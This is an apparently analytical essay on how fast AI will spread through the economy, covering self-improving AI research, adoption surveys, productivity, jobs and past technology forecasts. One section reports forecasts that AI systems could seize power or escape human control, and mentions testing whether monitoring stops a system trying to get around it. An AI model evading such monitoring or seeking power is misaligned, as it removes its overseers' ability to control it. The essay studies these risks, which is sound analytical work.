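Competition from new companies may force slow firms to reorganise faster. A new company has no installed base to write off, and it can hire few people, give most of the work to AI and design its procedures around it from the start. If it charges less than its older rivals, they will have to copy it or shrink. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could lead adoption.

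New firms also take time to grow. A share that starts at 1% of an industry and follows a logistic curve reaches half the industry in about seven years if it doubles every year at first, and in about 21 years if it grows by a quarter every year at first. American online shops had no old stores to protect either, but they grew slowly because they had to build warehouses and win customers. A translation agency that uses AI needs little beyond computers and clients, while a new hospital needs a building, licences, nurses and patients who trust it.

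Competition can also spread a technology quickly without much benefit to society. Narayanan and Kapoor give legal services and scientific research as examples. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents to keep up with each other, the case does not end sooner and the judge has more to read.

They also expect markets to discourage some uses, because a firm that cannot control its AI will make expensive mistakes. People who expect rapid change reply that a cheaper service with occasional mistakes often beats a slower and more careful one. The answer probably differs between industries, depending on who pays for the mistakes. A marketing firm can apologise for a bad advertisement, but a hospital that harms a patient may face a lawsuit and lose its licence.

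Economists could test whether competition forces firms to adopt AI by comparing firms founded around AI with older firms of similar size in each industry. If it does, the new firms should have lower costs and grow quickly, and the older ones should reorganise or lose customers within a few years. If older firms that have changed little are still as profitable after five or ten years, either the competitive pressure was weak or licences and customer loyalty protected them.

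### Whether laboratories need users

The research that makes AI more capable might not depend on customers the way products do. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, describes a company that automates its own research and creates AI far beyond human ability within about a year. Diffusion is still slow at that point, and most of the economy has barely adapted. In this scenario, the history of factories would not help forecast the decisive progress.

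The researcher Tom Davidson used an earlier model to estimate how long such a rise might last. He measured from when AI could readily do 20% of the thinking tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, to when it could do all of them. His central estimate in 2023 was about three years. In the model, AI takes over more of the research on chips and software, which produces better AI, which takes over still more of the research. The estimate covers what AI could do and leaves out most of the time employers would need to put it to work.

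Erdil describes a more extreme version of this loop, in which the number of chips stays fixed but better AI finds ways to get more out of the same chips and data, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

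The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees over eleven weeks. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of this acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

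The finding undermines one of Narayanan and Kapoor's early examples, since in April 2025 they said AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. But the size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from other companies. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

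AI research has bottlenecks of its own. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2021–24, but METR estimated that its models were improving only twice as fast. If researchers had spent half their time writing code, eliminating that time would at most have doubled their output. Some of the extra code was probably also longer or less useful than what people would have written themselves.

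Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a doubling of the pace of research puts Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timetable, and that a simple extrapolation leads to fully automated research in less than a year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already does. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to make as much progress in a single year as it made in the about six years between the models GPT-3 and GPT-6. If the steps of research happen in sequence, a sixfold speed-up means completing them in a sixth of the original time. Researchers who have already doubled their pace would have to cut the remaining time by two-thirds, and much of that time is spent running experiments on a limited number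 of chips.

Patel (2026) expects this mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* recounts how models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for customers. Patel argues that AI research is similar, because a laboratory can measure whether a change makes training cheaper or a model more capable, and mostly does not care whether the change leads to a beautiful theory.

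A computer scientist might object that someone has to choose what to measure. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work is turning a vague aim into a measure that AI cannot cheat. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also cites a study with Jerry Han, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without experts from other fields.

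Kapoor and colleagues tested AI on less orderly research by giving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, open-ended projects in AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. Patel could answer that a laboratory needs better models rather than good papers. That reply is fair if most progress comes from many small, measurable improvements, but weak if progress depends on people choosing the right problem.

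Narayanan and Kapoor claimed too much if they meant that each round of progress can begin only after the last one has spread through society. Anthropic's faster progress came largely from using AI on its own work. But a more capable model may still do badly in a hospital that is new to it, as Epic's tool did. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at most jobs, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit Patel's videos. The prediction that research skill will soon turn into general competence has not yet been tested.

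Researchers could test whether AI can avoid the earlier delays by giving successive models unfamiliar jobs in real workplaces and timing how long each takes to become as reliable as a new employee. If the time shrinks from one model to the next without any training on data from such workplaces, laboratories can make useful progress without users. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that people who expect slow progress should revise their view if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or largely automates more than half of AI research.

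### How far apart the forecasts are

These disagreements produce very different dates. The forecasts below are for what AI will be able to do, and the last two come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite:

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human experts in every field | by 2030 |
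| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 | more than 50% likely |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 | about 20% likely |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |

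Erdil is the sceptic among these recent forecasters, but his median of 2040 is only fourteen years away. American factories took longer than that to get half their power from electric motors. A person can doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself and still expect it to change the economy faster than electricity did.

A forecaster cannot use the survey to estimate how long society will take to adopt AI, though Sarma and colleagues read the 69 years between its two medians partly in this way. In both questions, the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, regardless of whether employers adopted it. Since machines that outperform people at every task could also do every job, much of the gap must come from asking about tasks in one question and occupations in the other.

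Narayanan and Kapoor offer no date. Supporters of *AI 2027* asked them what 2027 would look like, and they answered that it would look much like 2025. They regard detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 as useful only to people who already accept the other side's assumptions. Declining to give a date is honest about uncertainty, but it makes a forecast of "decades" hard to test until those decades have passed.

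In 2025 they argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the AI system, but admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improvement. Narayanan still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. But if the forecast of slow change has this exception, its reliability depends on how likely self-improvement is, which the history of electricity cannot show.

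### Harm and power without wide adoption

Most delays in earlier technologies arose because millions of people had to buy, learn or agree to something. An economy cannot grow much faster until many firms change how they work, but a small group that wants to steal, sabotage or seize power may not need anyone else to adopt anything. The US Army had atomic bombs long before utilities had nuclear power, and the "I love you" virus spread using only the email accounts people already had.

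Some researchers think AI could soon give a few people, or AI systems themselves, this kind of power. According to Patel's summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control to AI systems within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Neither forecast depends on hospitals, law firms or factories reorganising first.

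Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves time to prepare. But a company can deploy a new model in its own research the same week it finishes developing it. Their better argument is that intelligence is not the same as power. Operators can limit what an AI system has access to, monitor it, build in automatic shut-offs and use simpler systems to check its work. How well this protects people depends on whether operators take these precautions and whether they work against a very capable system. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does not make these precautions more effective.

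Physical bottlenecks still protect against some dangers. Someone who learns from AI how to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. An AI system trying to take over a country would need people or machines to act for it. An attack on computers needs much less, because the targets are already connected.

Slow diffusion can even make such attacks more dangerous. Suppose AI finds a flaw in a program used by 10,000 organisations, and each month half of those still exposed install the repair. After three months, 1,250 are still exposed, and an attacker needs only one of them. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Building resilience requires many organisations to change, so it faces the same delays as any other complementary change.

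Evaluators can test for these dangers directly. They can give a small team, or an AI system working alone, a limited budget and ordinary equipment, then measure what it can do to a realistic but harmless target. They can also test whether monitoring and restricted access stop a system that is trying to get around them. Adoption figures can't replace these tests, because a dangerous system might have only one user.

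## How far AI has spread

AI's effects on everyday work depend on how many people use it and how much of their work they use it for. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, most working-age Americans use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Far fewer use it for much of their work, and economists disagree about whether it has raised productivity yet.

### People

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. The company had reached 900 million in late February, according to CTV News, so the number of users grew by about a third in seven months. These figures count someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who works with the model all day.

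The most quoted figure for AI use at work is Gallup's 2025 finding that 40% of American employees used it at least a few times a year, up from about 20% in 2023. Only 8% used it daily. Gallup's figure had reached 50% by the end of 2025, but the Pew Research Center found in September 2025 that only 21% of workers did at least some of their work with AI. The gap is probably due to the questions, since an occasional user would count in Gallup's figure but could tell Pew that AI did "not much" of their work.

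A third survey, designed to match the government's own labour survey, is the most useful for following changes over time. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, report that 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in May 2026, and that 45% of workers used it for their jobs. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, breaks down an earlier round of the same survey by frequency:

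| Use of generative AI at work, November 2025 | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| At all | 41% |
| At least once in the past week | 35% |
| Daily in the past week | 12% |

These figures may be too low, because people don't always notice AI built into other software. The trend is also less certain than it looks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one recent survey in which use at work fell, alongside the two in which it rose.

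### Firms

In September 2023 the US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025. The question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that wrote its advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no.

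In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to 17%. The increase was largest in sectors where the old wording had excluded the most AI use. Reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing, compared with 47% in professional services.

The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", followed by a note giving the old name. The new wording seems to have made little difference to the results. The share of businesses that reported using AI was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

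Measuring growth separately under each wording and multiplying the results gives a little less than fourfold growth in business use. Joining these figures into one series would overstate the growth as nearly sevenfold in three years.

The speed of adoption depends much less on the wording. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.6% two years later gives a takeover time of 8.6 years. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% under the broader wording gives 8.7 years. The match is this close partly by luck, since results often move by half a point or more between surveys. Still, about nine years is far shorter than the 30 years that electric motors took in American factories. The comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it should, though, because the figure for motors measured their share of factory power, while the Census figure counts any firm that used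 AI even once in two weeks.

Most American firms are tiny, so a count of firms is a poor guide to where people work. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of the total but employ 56% of workers, and about 41% of these large firms used AI by early October. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that 18% of all firms used AI around the start of the year, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

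Other surveys give much higher numbers. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives in November 2025, 78% of employees worked at firms that used some form of AI, and 54% worked at firms that used language models. Allen suggests that executives may know more about their firms' AI than whoever fills in the Census form, but may also feel pressure to claim that they use it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. This figure is based on customers of Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software. These customers are probably quicker than most firms to buy new software.

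Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI well. Around the start of 2026, their answers implied that 22% would be using it within six months, and by late July 21.8% were.

### How much of the work

The share of work hours in which people use AI is much smaller than the share of workers or firms that use it. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimated that Americans used generative AI during 5.7% of their work hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. The average time each user spends using it at work has since stayed roughly flat, so growth in the number of users would have raised the share to about 7% by May 2026.

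Average time spent using AI can stay flat while individuals use it more, because newcomers who use it less bring the average down. For example, if 30 people use AI for five hours a week, and a year later they use it for six hours while 15 newcomers use it for three, the average is still five hours. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, which fits this explanation.

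AI adoption has been described as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but no task has a rate of AI use above 61% among the people who do it. The task with that rate is reading documents to gather technical information. Firms also use AI narrowly. Of those that use it, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

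Surveys of working time almost entirely miss AI use through an application programming interface (API). Companies use an API to connect their own software to a model, which can then process invoices or answer customers without anyone opening a chat window. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how customers use its model Claude, reported in September 2025 that business customers handed over whole tasks in 77% of their API use, compared with about half of ordinary chats. API use was also more concentrated on particular tasks, and the January 2026 edition found that it had become more so. Firms seem to have automated a few tasks heavily instead of using AI a little everywhere.

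The June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026), covers mainly chat and coding tools, but it shows why hours of use are becoming a worse measure of depth. Writing a blog post in chat typically takes 13 rounds of conversation. In Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work through a task alone, it typically takes a single human prompt. If more people switch to such tools, AI could do more of the work while workers report fewer hours of using it.

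### The PC and the internet at the same age

To give each technology the same kind of start date, Bick, Blandin and Deming count from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. They then count anyone who uses the technology at all:

| About three years after launch | Used by adults anywhere | Used by workers at work |
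|---|---|---|
| Personal computer (1984) | 20% | 25% |
| Internet (1998) | 30% | no comparable figure |
| Generative AI (2025) | 55% | 41% |

The question about AI use at work was copied from the one government interviewers asked about computers from 1984 on, so the last column is unusually consistent. About 47% of workers used a computer at work in 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC was released. Generative AI had almost reached that level after three and a half years. The 1984 figure also includes people who worked at terminals connected to a mainframe, so PC adoption was probably even further behind that of generative AI.

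In their working paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) concluded that generative AI was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. In the later journal version, they say it was spreading faster.

Counting only daily use could reverse the ranking. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 12% of workers used generative AI every day. The 25% who used a computer at work in 1984 included typists, bookkeepers and airline clerks who sat at one all day. If more than half of that 25% used a computer daily, computers were ahead of AI by this measure.

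Moving AI's start date back matters just as much. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020. Counting from then nearly erases AI's lead, since AI had reached 55% of adults after five years, and Pew found that about half of American adults were online in 2000, five years after the internet opened to commerce. Counting from 2017, when Google researchers published the design on which these models are based, puts the internet ahead, with about 60% of adults after eight years compared with AI's 55%. But that compares AI's invention with the internet's commercial launch, which came decades after the internet was invented. Counting both from invention, AI still spread faster.

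These figures show that people can start using AI very quickly, but not that they will reorganise their work around it as quickly.

### Software and medicine

Software development is one of the fastest-changing fields. In surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 79% of software developers used generative AI at work. By Anthropic's count, computing and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of Claude's use but 4% of American jobs. Programmers already work on computers, can test the results within minutes and can undo most mistakes.

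Anthropic is an extreme case, because it sells the technology it is using and few other employers have as much access to it or as much reason to make it work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that people were directing interactively. Output per person rose in coding, sales and contracts, but people's attention became the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents instead.

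Medicine is usually cited as a slow sector, and bedside care fits that description. Only 10% of licensed practical nurses used generative AI at work, and none of the workers surveyed used it to collect specimens from patients, take physical measurements or prepare treatment areas. These rates are rough, because the samples for individual occupations and tasks can be as small as 20 answers, but the difference from programmers is far too large to be due to chance.

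As businesses, however, health care providers use AI slightly more than the rest of the economy. In early October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 24.6% of all firms, but a month later their lead had shrunk to 0.3 points. Nursing homes and other residential facilities used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices. A clinic can use AI for letters, bills and notes as easily as an insurance office can, and still treat patients as before, so claims about how fast medicine is adopting AI need to specify which part of medicine they cover.

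### Productivity

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that American output per hour had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the theory of the productivity J-curve, thought AI's benefits were starting to appear. The same month Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said he could find no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation.

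The surveys of use can show how large AI's contribution might be. Bick and colleagues calculate it by adding up, over all tasks,

gain = Σ (ω × a × g)

where ω is a task's share of all work, a is the share of workers who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes them. If AI helps 30% of workers with tasks that make up a fifth of all work, and makes them 25% more productive at those tasks, total output rises by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 1.5%.

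In August 2025, workers reported that generative AI saved them time equal to 1.6% of all hours worked. From this, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that the technology could have raised output per hour by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, or about half a percentage point a year. That would be a large contribution from one technology, but it is less than half of the extra growth Brynjolfsson identified in 2025. The estimate could be too high, because people may spend the saved time on something other than work, or too low, because it leaves out tasks that AI does without a worker. Productivity growth also varies a great deal from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology, so one year of high growth cannot show whether AI is the cause.

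*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a point a year, which is roughly what the workers' answers imply for the recent past. By comparison, productivity in American factories grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

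The most direct test of the J-curve for AI comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson used Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of firms in 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and profitable at first. They held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, as one might expect of a factory changing how it works. Older businesses lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from giving up established management practices, such as monitoring production targets. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

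The size of the initial dip is very uncertain. In a simple comparison, adopters' productivity was 1.33 percentage points lower. Better-run firms are more likely to adopt AI, which hides part of the loss, and correcting for this raises the estimate to around 60 points. Few factories could survive such a loss, so it can hardly describe a typical adopter. The later gains are also less certain than they look, because the average includes only firms that survived and omits any early adopters that AI projects helped to ruin. The technology was mostly machine vision, prediction and similar tools built into production lines. A chatbot costs much less to install or abandon, so its dip may be shallower and its eventual gains smaller.

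### Jobs

Few firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported that AI had increased their total employment over the past six months, 2.0% that it had decreased it, and 95.7% that it had made no difference. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

A survey question about whether AI has changed a company's number of employees can miss a slowdown in hiring. A company that would have hired ten graduates, but hires none because AI does their work, still has the same number of employees and may report no change. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic's own technical hiring has also shifted away from junior positions. Companies that agree to discuss their use of Claude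 are not typical, but the pattern matters because entry-level workers would feel it first.

Payroll records show a similar pattern across the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology companies came at about the same time and may explain part of the fall. Exposure is also an imperfect measure of AI use, because it estimates what AI could do in an occupation. Bick and colleagues compared several exposure scores with workers' actual use and found that the scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences between occupations. Clerical workers, for instance, are highly exposed but use AI less than their scores predict.

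How a firm uses AI seems to matter more for job cuts than whether it uses AI at all. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report cuts if they had put AI into many business functions or invested heavily in it. Once they allowed for this, employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no clear link with cuts. If firms move from this individual use to broader adoption or heavier investment, the small number now reporting cuts will be a poor guide to later numbers.

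### Which view fits so far

The view that lags are shrinking best fits the spread of AI among people. Nearly half of American workers began using generative AI within three and a half years, and businesses are adopting it several times faster than factories adopted electric motors. As with mobile phones and web shops, this speed needs qualifying, because AI spread over devices and connections that already existed.

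AI's effects so far look much more like slow change than fast change. AI assists with about 7% of work hours, most firms that use it do so for only a few purposes, and few executives can see a difference in their results. Electricity also had limited use and little visible effect on business results in 1900, so these facts don't rule out a later surge.

Some evidence specifically supports a surge. The companies Anthropic interviewed said that the most valuable uses often required them to reorganise jobs and workplaces, and McElheran and colleagues observed a dip followed by growth. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI more broadly performed better commercially. But successful firms can afford more experiments, so good performance may have led to wider use of AI instead of the reverse. The best way to distinguish a surge from a long disappointment would be to follow similar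 firms over time as some reorganise around generative AI and others do not, and none of these studies did this.

National figures on use cannot separate them either, because nobody knows how high use will eventually rise. If AI's share of work hours rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 7% in May 2026 along a logistic curve, those two figures fit both a high ceiling and a low one. If AI will eventually assist with all work, the curve reaches its midpoint around 2033, and most of the effects are still to come. If the ceiling is 20% of work hours, the midpoint comes in 2027.

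## Forecasting social change when adoption takes time

Forecasting AI's effects requires guessing how fast its use will grow and where that growth will stop. Earlier forecasters had to make the same guesses about computers, nuclear power and space travel, and several researchers have since checked how those forecasts turned out. Fewer than half the forecasts came true in most of these checks, but the hit rates range from under a fifth to about three-quarters. Much of that spread comes from differences in scoring rules.

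### How often old forecasts came true

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US military, began one of the first systematic attempts to forecast several decades ahead. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 took part. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The experts never met, because a forceful speaker might have swayed the others, but they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own. For most events, each expert gave the year by which they thought the event had an even chance of having happened, and the final forecast was the median of those years. RAND called this procedure the Delphi method.

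The Delphi method was good at producing agreement. The experts' median forecast for when personality-changing drugs would be widely used and accepted was initially 2050, then 2000 in the next round and 1983 in the last. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and the panel's membership had varied, but nobody had learned anything about such drugs that could justify a shift of 67 years. A decade later, in *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called the technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

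The RAND panels predicted that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the moon and astronauts would have flown past Mars and Venus. They also predicted that automated communication would have produced a universal language by 2000. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), an informal review by RAND, also lists some successes, including artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation.

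*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, each looking at least ten years ahead. A forecast of a single date counted as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after that date, so something forecast in 1964 for 1984 had to happen between 1978 and 1990. By this rule, 35% of all the forecasts were right, but only 11 of the 61 (18%) from the RAND study were.

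Forecasters who extended numerical trends did much better, with 38 right out of 80. Experts can go wrong when they adjust a trend, as the RAND panel did with world population. It expected birth control to slow growth and forecast 5.1 billion people for 2000. Steady growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given 6.4 billion, which is closer to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

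Mullins concluded that every forecasting method was more accurate than random guessing, which would have been right 21% of the time. The evidence does not support this for expert opinion, which was right 17% of the time. The statistical test could show only that a method was clearly worse than guessing, and 17% was too close to 21% for that. Mullins also found that forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were as accurate as those for ten. This is partly because the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast but nine years on a thirty-year one.

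### How scorers change the score

The best-known forecasts of the period appeared in *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the physicist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel later rated each forecast for Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

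*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges rated the book's forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What were they thinking?". A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", and about 45% passed. Mullins applied the 30% rule to 32 forecasts from the same book and judged 12 of them (38%) correct.

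Kahn and Wiener's larger mistake was overconfidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also separately listed 25 less likely innovations, with odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they thought each item on the main list was more than 83% likely.

The cost of such overconfidence is easy to calculate. A common penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If someone states 90% for every item and 45% come true, the average penalty is

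0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45

Kahn and Wiener knew a great deal about technology, but they would have done better on this measure by giving every item a 50% probability. Their error score would then have been only 0.25.

Scorers have disagreed widely about the accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. In 1999 Kurzweil published a long list of forecasts for 2009, and he later counted 102 of 108 as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the list into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. One group rated 42% true or weakly true, and another rated 30% that way. For Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements and rated 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, according to the news site Slashdot.

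The way a forecast is divided into statements also affects its score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so a mistaken forecast scored 50% because most roads had not changed.

Scorers must also decide how to count forecast events that have not happened yet. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, and that 89% of them named lines of research that had produced results or still looked promising. Albright's judges could put a promising technology under "Not Yet", which did not count as a success.

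### Devices and their effects

If adoption takes time and depends on other people's choices, forecasts of a technology's social effects should fail more often than forecasts of the technology itself. The best direct comparison comes from three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports how the consultancy Arb Research scored the forecasts in their non-fiction, most of which looked at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky gives totals for all forecasts and for those about technology alone, so subtraction gives the rest, which concern technology's interaction with the economy or culture:

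| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about economic or cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did worse on effects. The gap for Clarke, who made most of the forecasts, is small enough that it may be partly chance, and the table leaves out forecasts that were too ambiguous to score. Some of the scores are also open to dispute. Heinlein forecast in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and people first flew in space twelve years later, but Arb marked the forecast wrong. A reader of Karnofsky's article objected to that score. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model rescore some of Asimov's forecasts, and its scores matched Arb's on seven out of ten.

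In Mullins's results, the accuracy of social forecasts varied by subject. Forecasts about population were right 41% of the time, slightly more often than those about technology (37%), but forecasts about the economy were right only 18% of the time. Most of the people who will be alive in fifteen years have already been born, whereas next decade's economy depends on many decisions people have not yet made. Some apparently technical forecasts also depend on such decisions. RAND's experts were right that astronauts could reach the moon, but a permanent base there needed Congress to keep paying after the first landings.

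Forecasters can also be wrong about whether a technology will have any effect. In the 1990s some scholars expected the internet to revive community life and others expected it to isolate people. Anderson and Stoneman (2009), in *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, compared these expectations with time-use diaries from four rich countries. Between 1999 and 2005 the share of British adults who went online rose from 14% to 61%. Yet the average time people spent working, socialising, reading and watching television had hardly changed over decades.

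A survey that followed the same people over time did find a small, delayed effect. In their first year online, heavier users socialised as much as anyone else. Over two years, each extra hour online was associated with about six minutes less socialising. The diaries ended before most people had smartphones, and they measured how long people spent with friends but not how they arranged to meet. Still, a forecaster in 1995 who correctly predicted that most people would soon be online could easily have been wrong about which activities they would spend less time on.

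### Driverless cars and solar panels

*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but notes that computers and wireless telephones surprised even some of their inventors. Two recent cases show large errors in each direction.

In 2012, Google cofounder Sergey Brin said that the public would be able to ride in driverless cars within five years. In 2016, Ford promised cars without steering wheels for ride-hailing services by 2021. The same year, Lyft cofounder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the ride-hailing company's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

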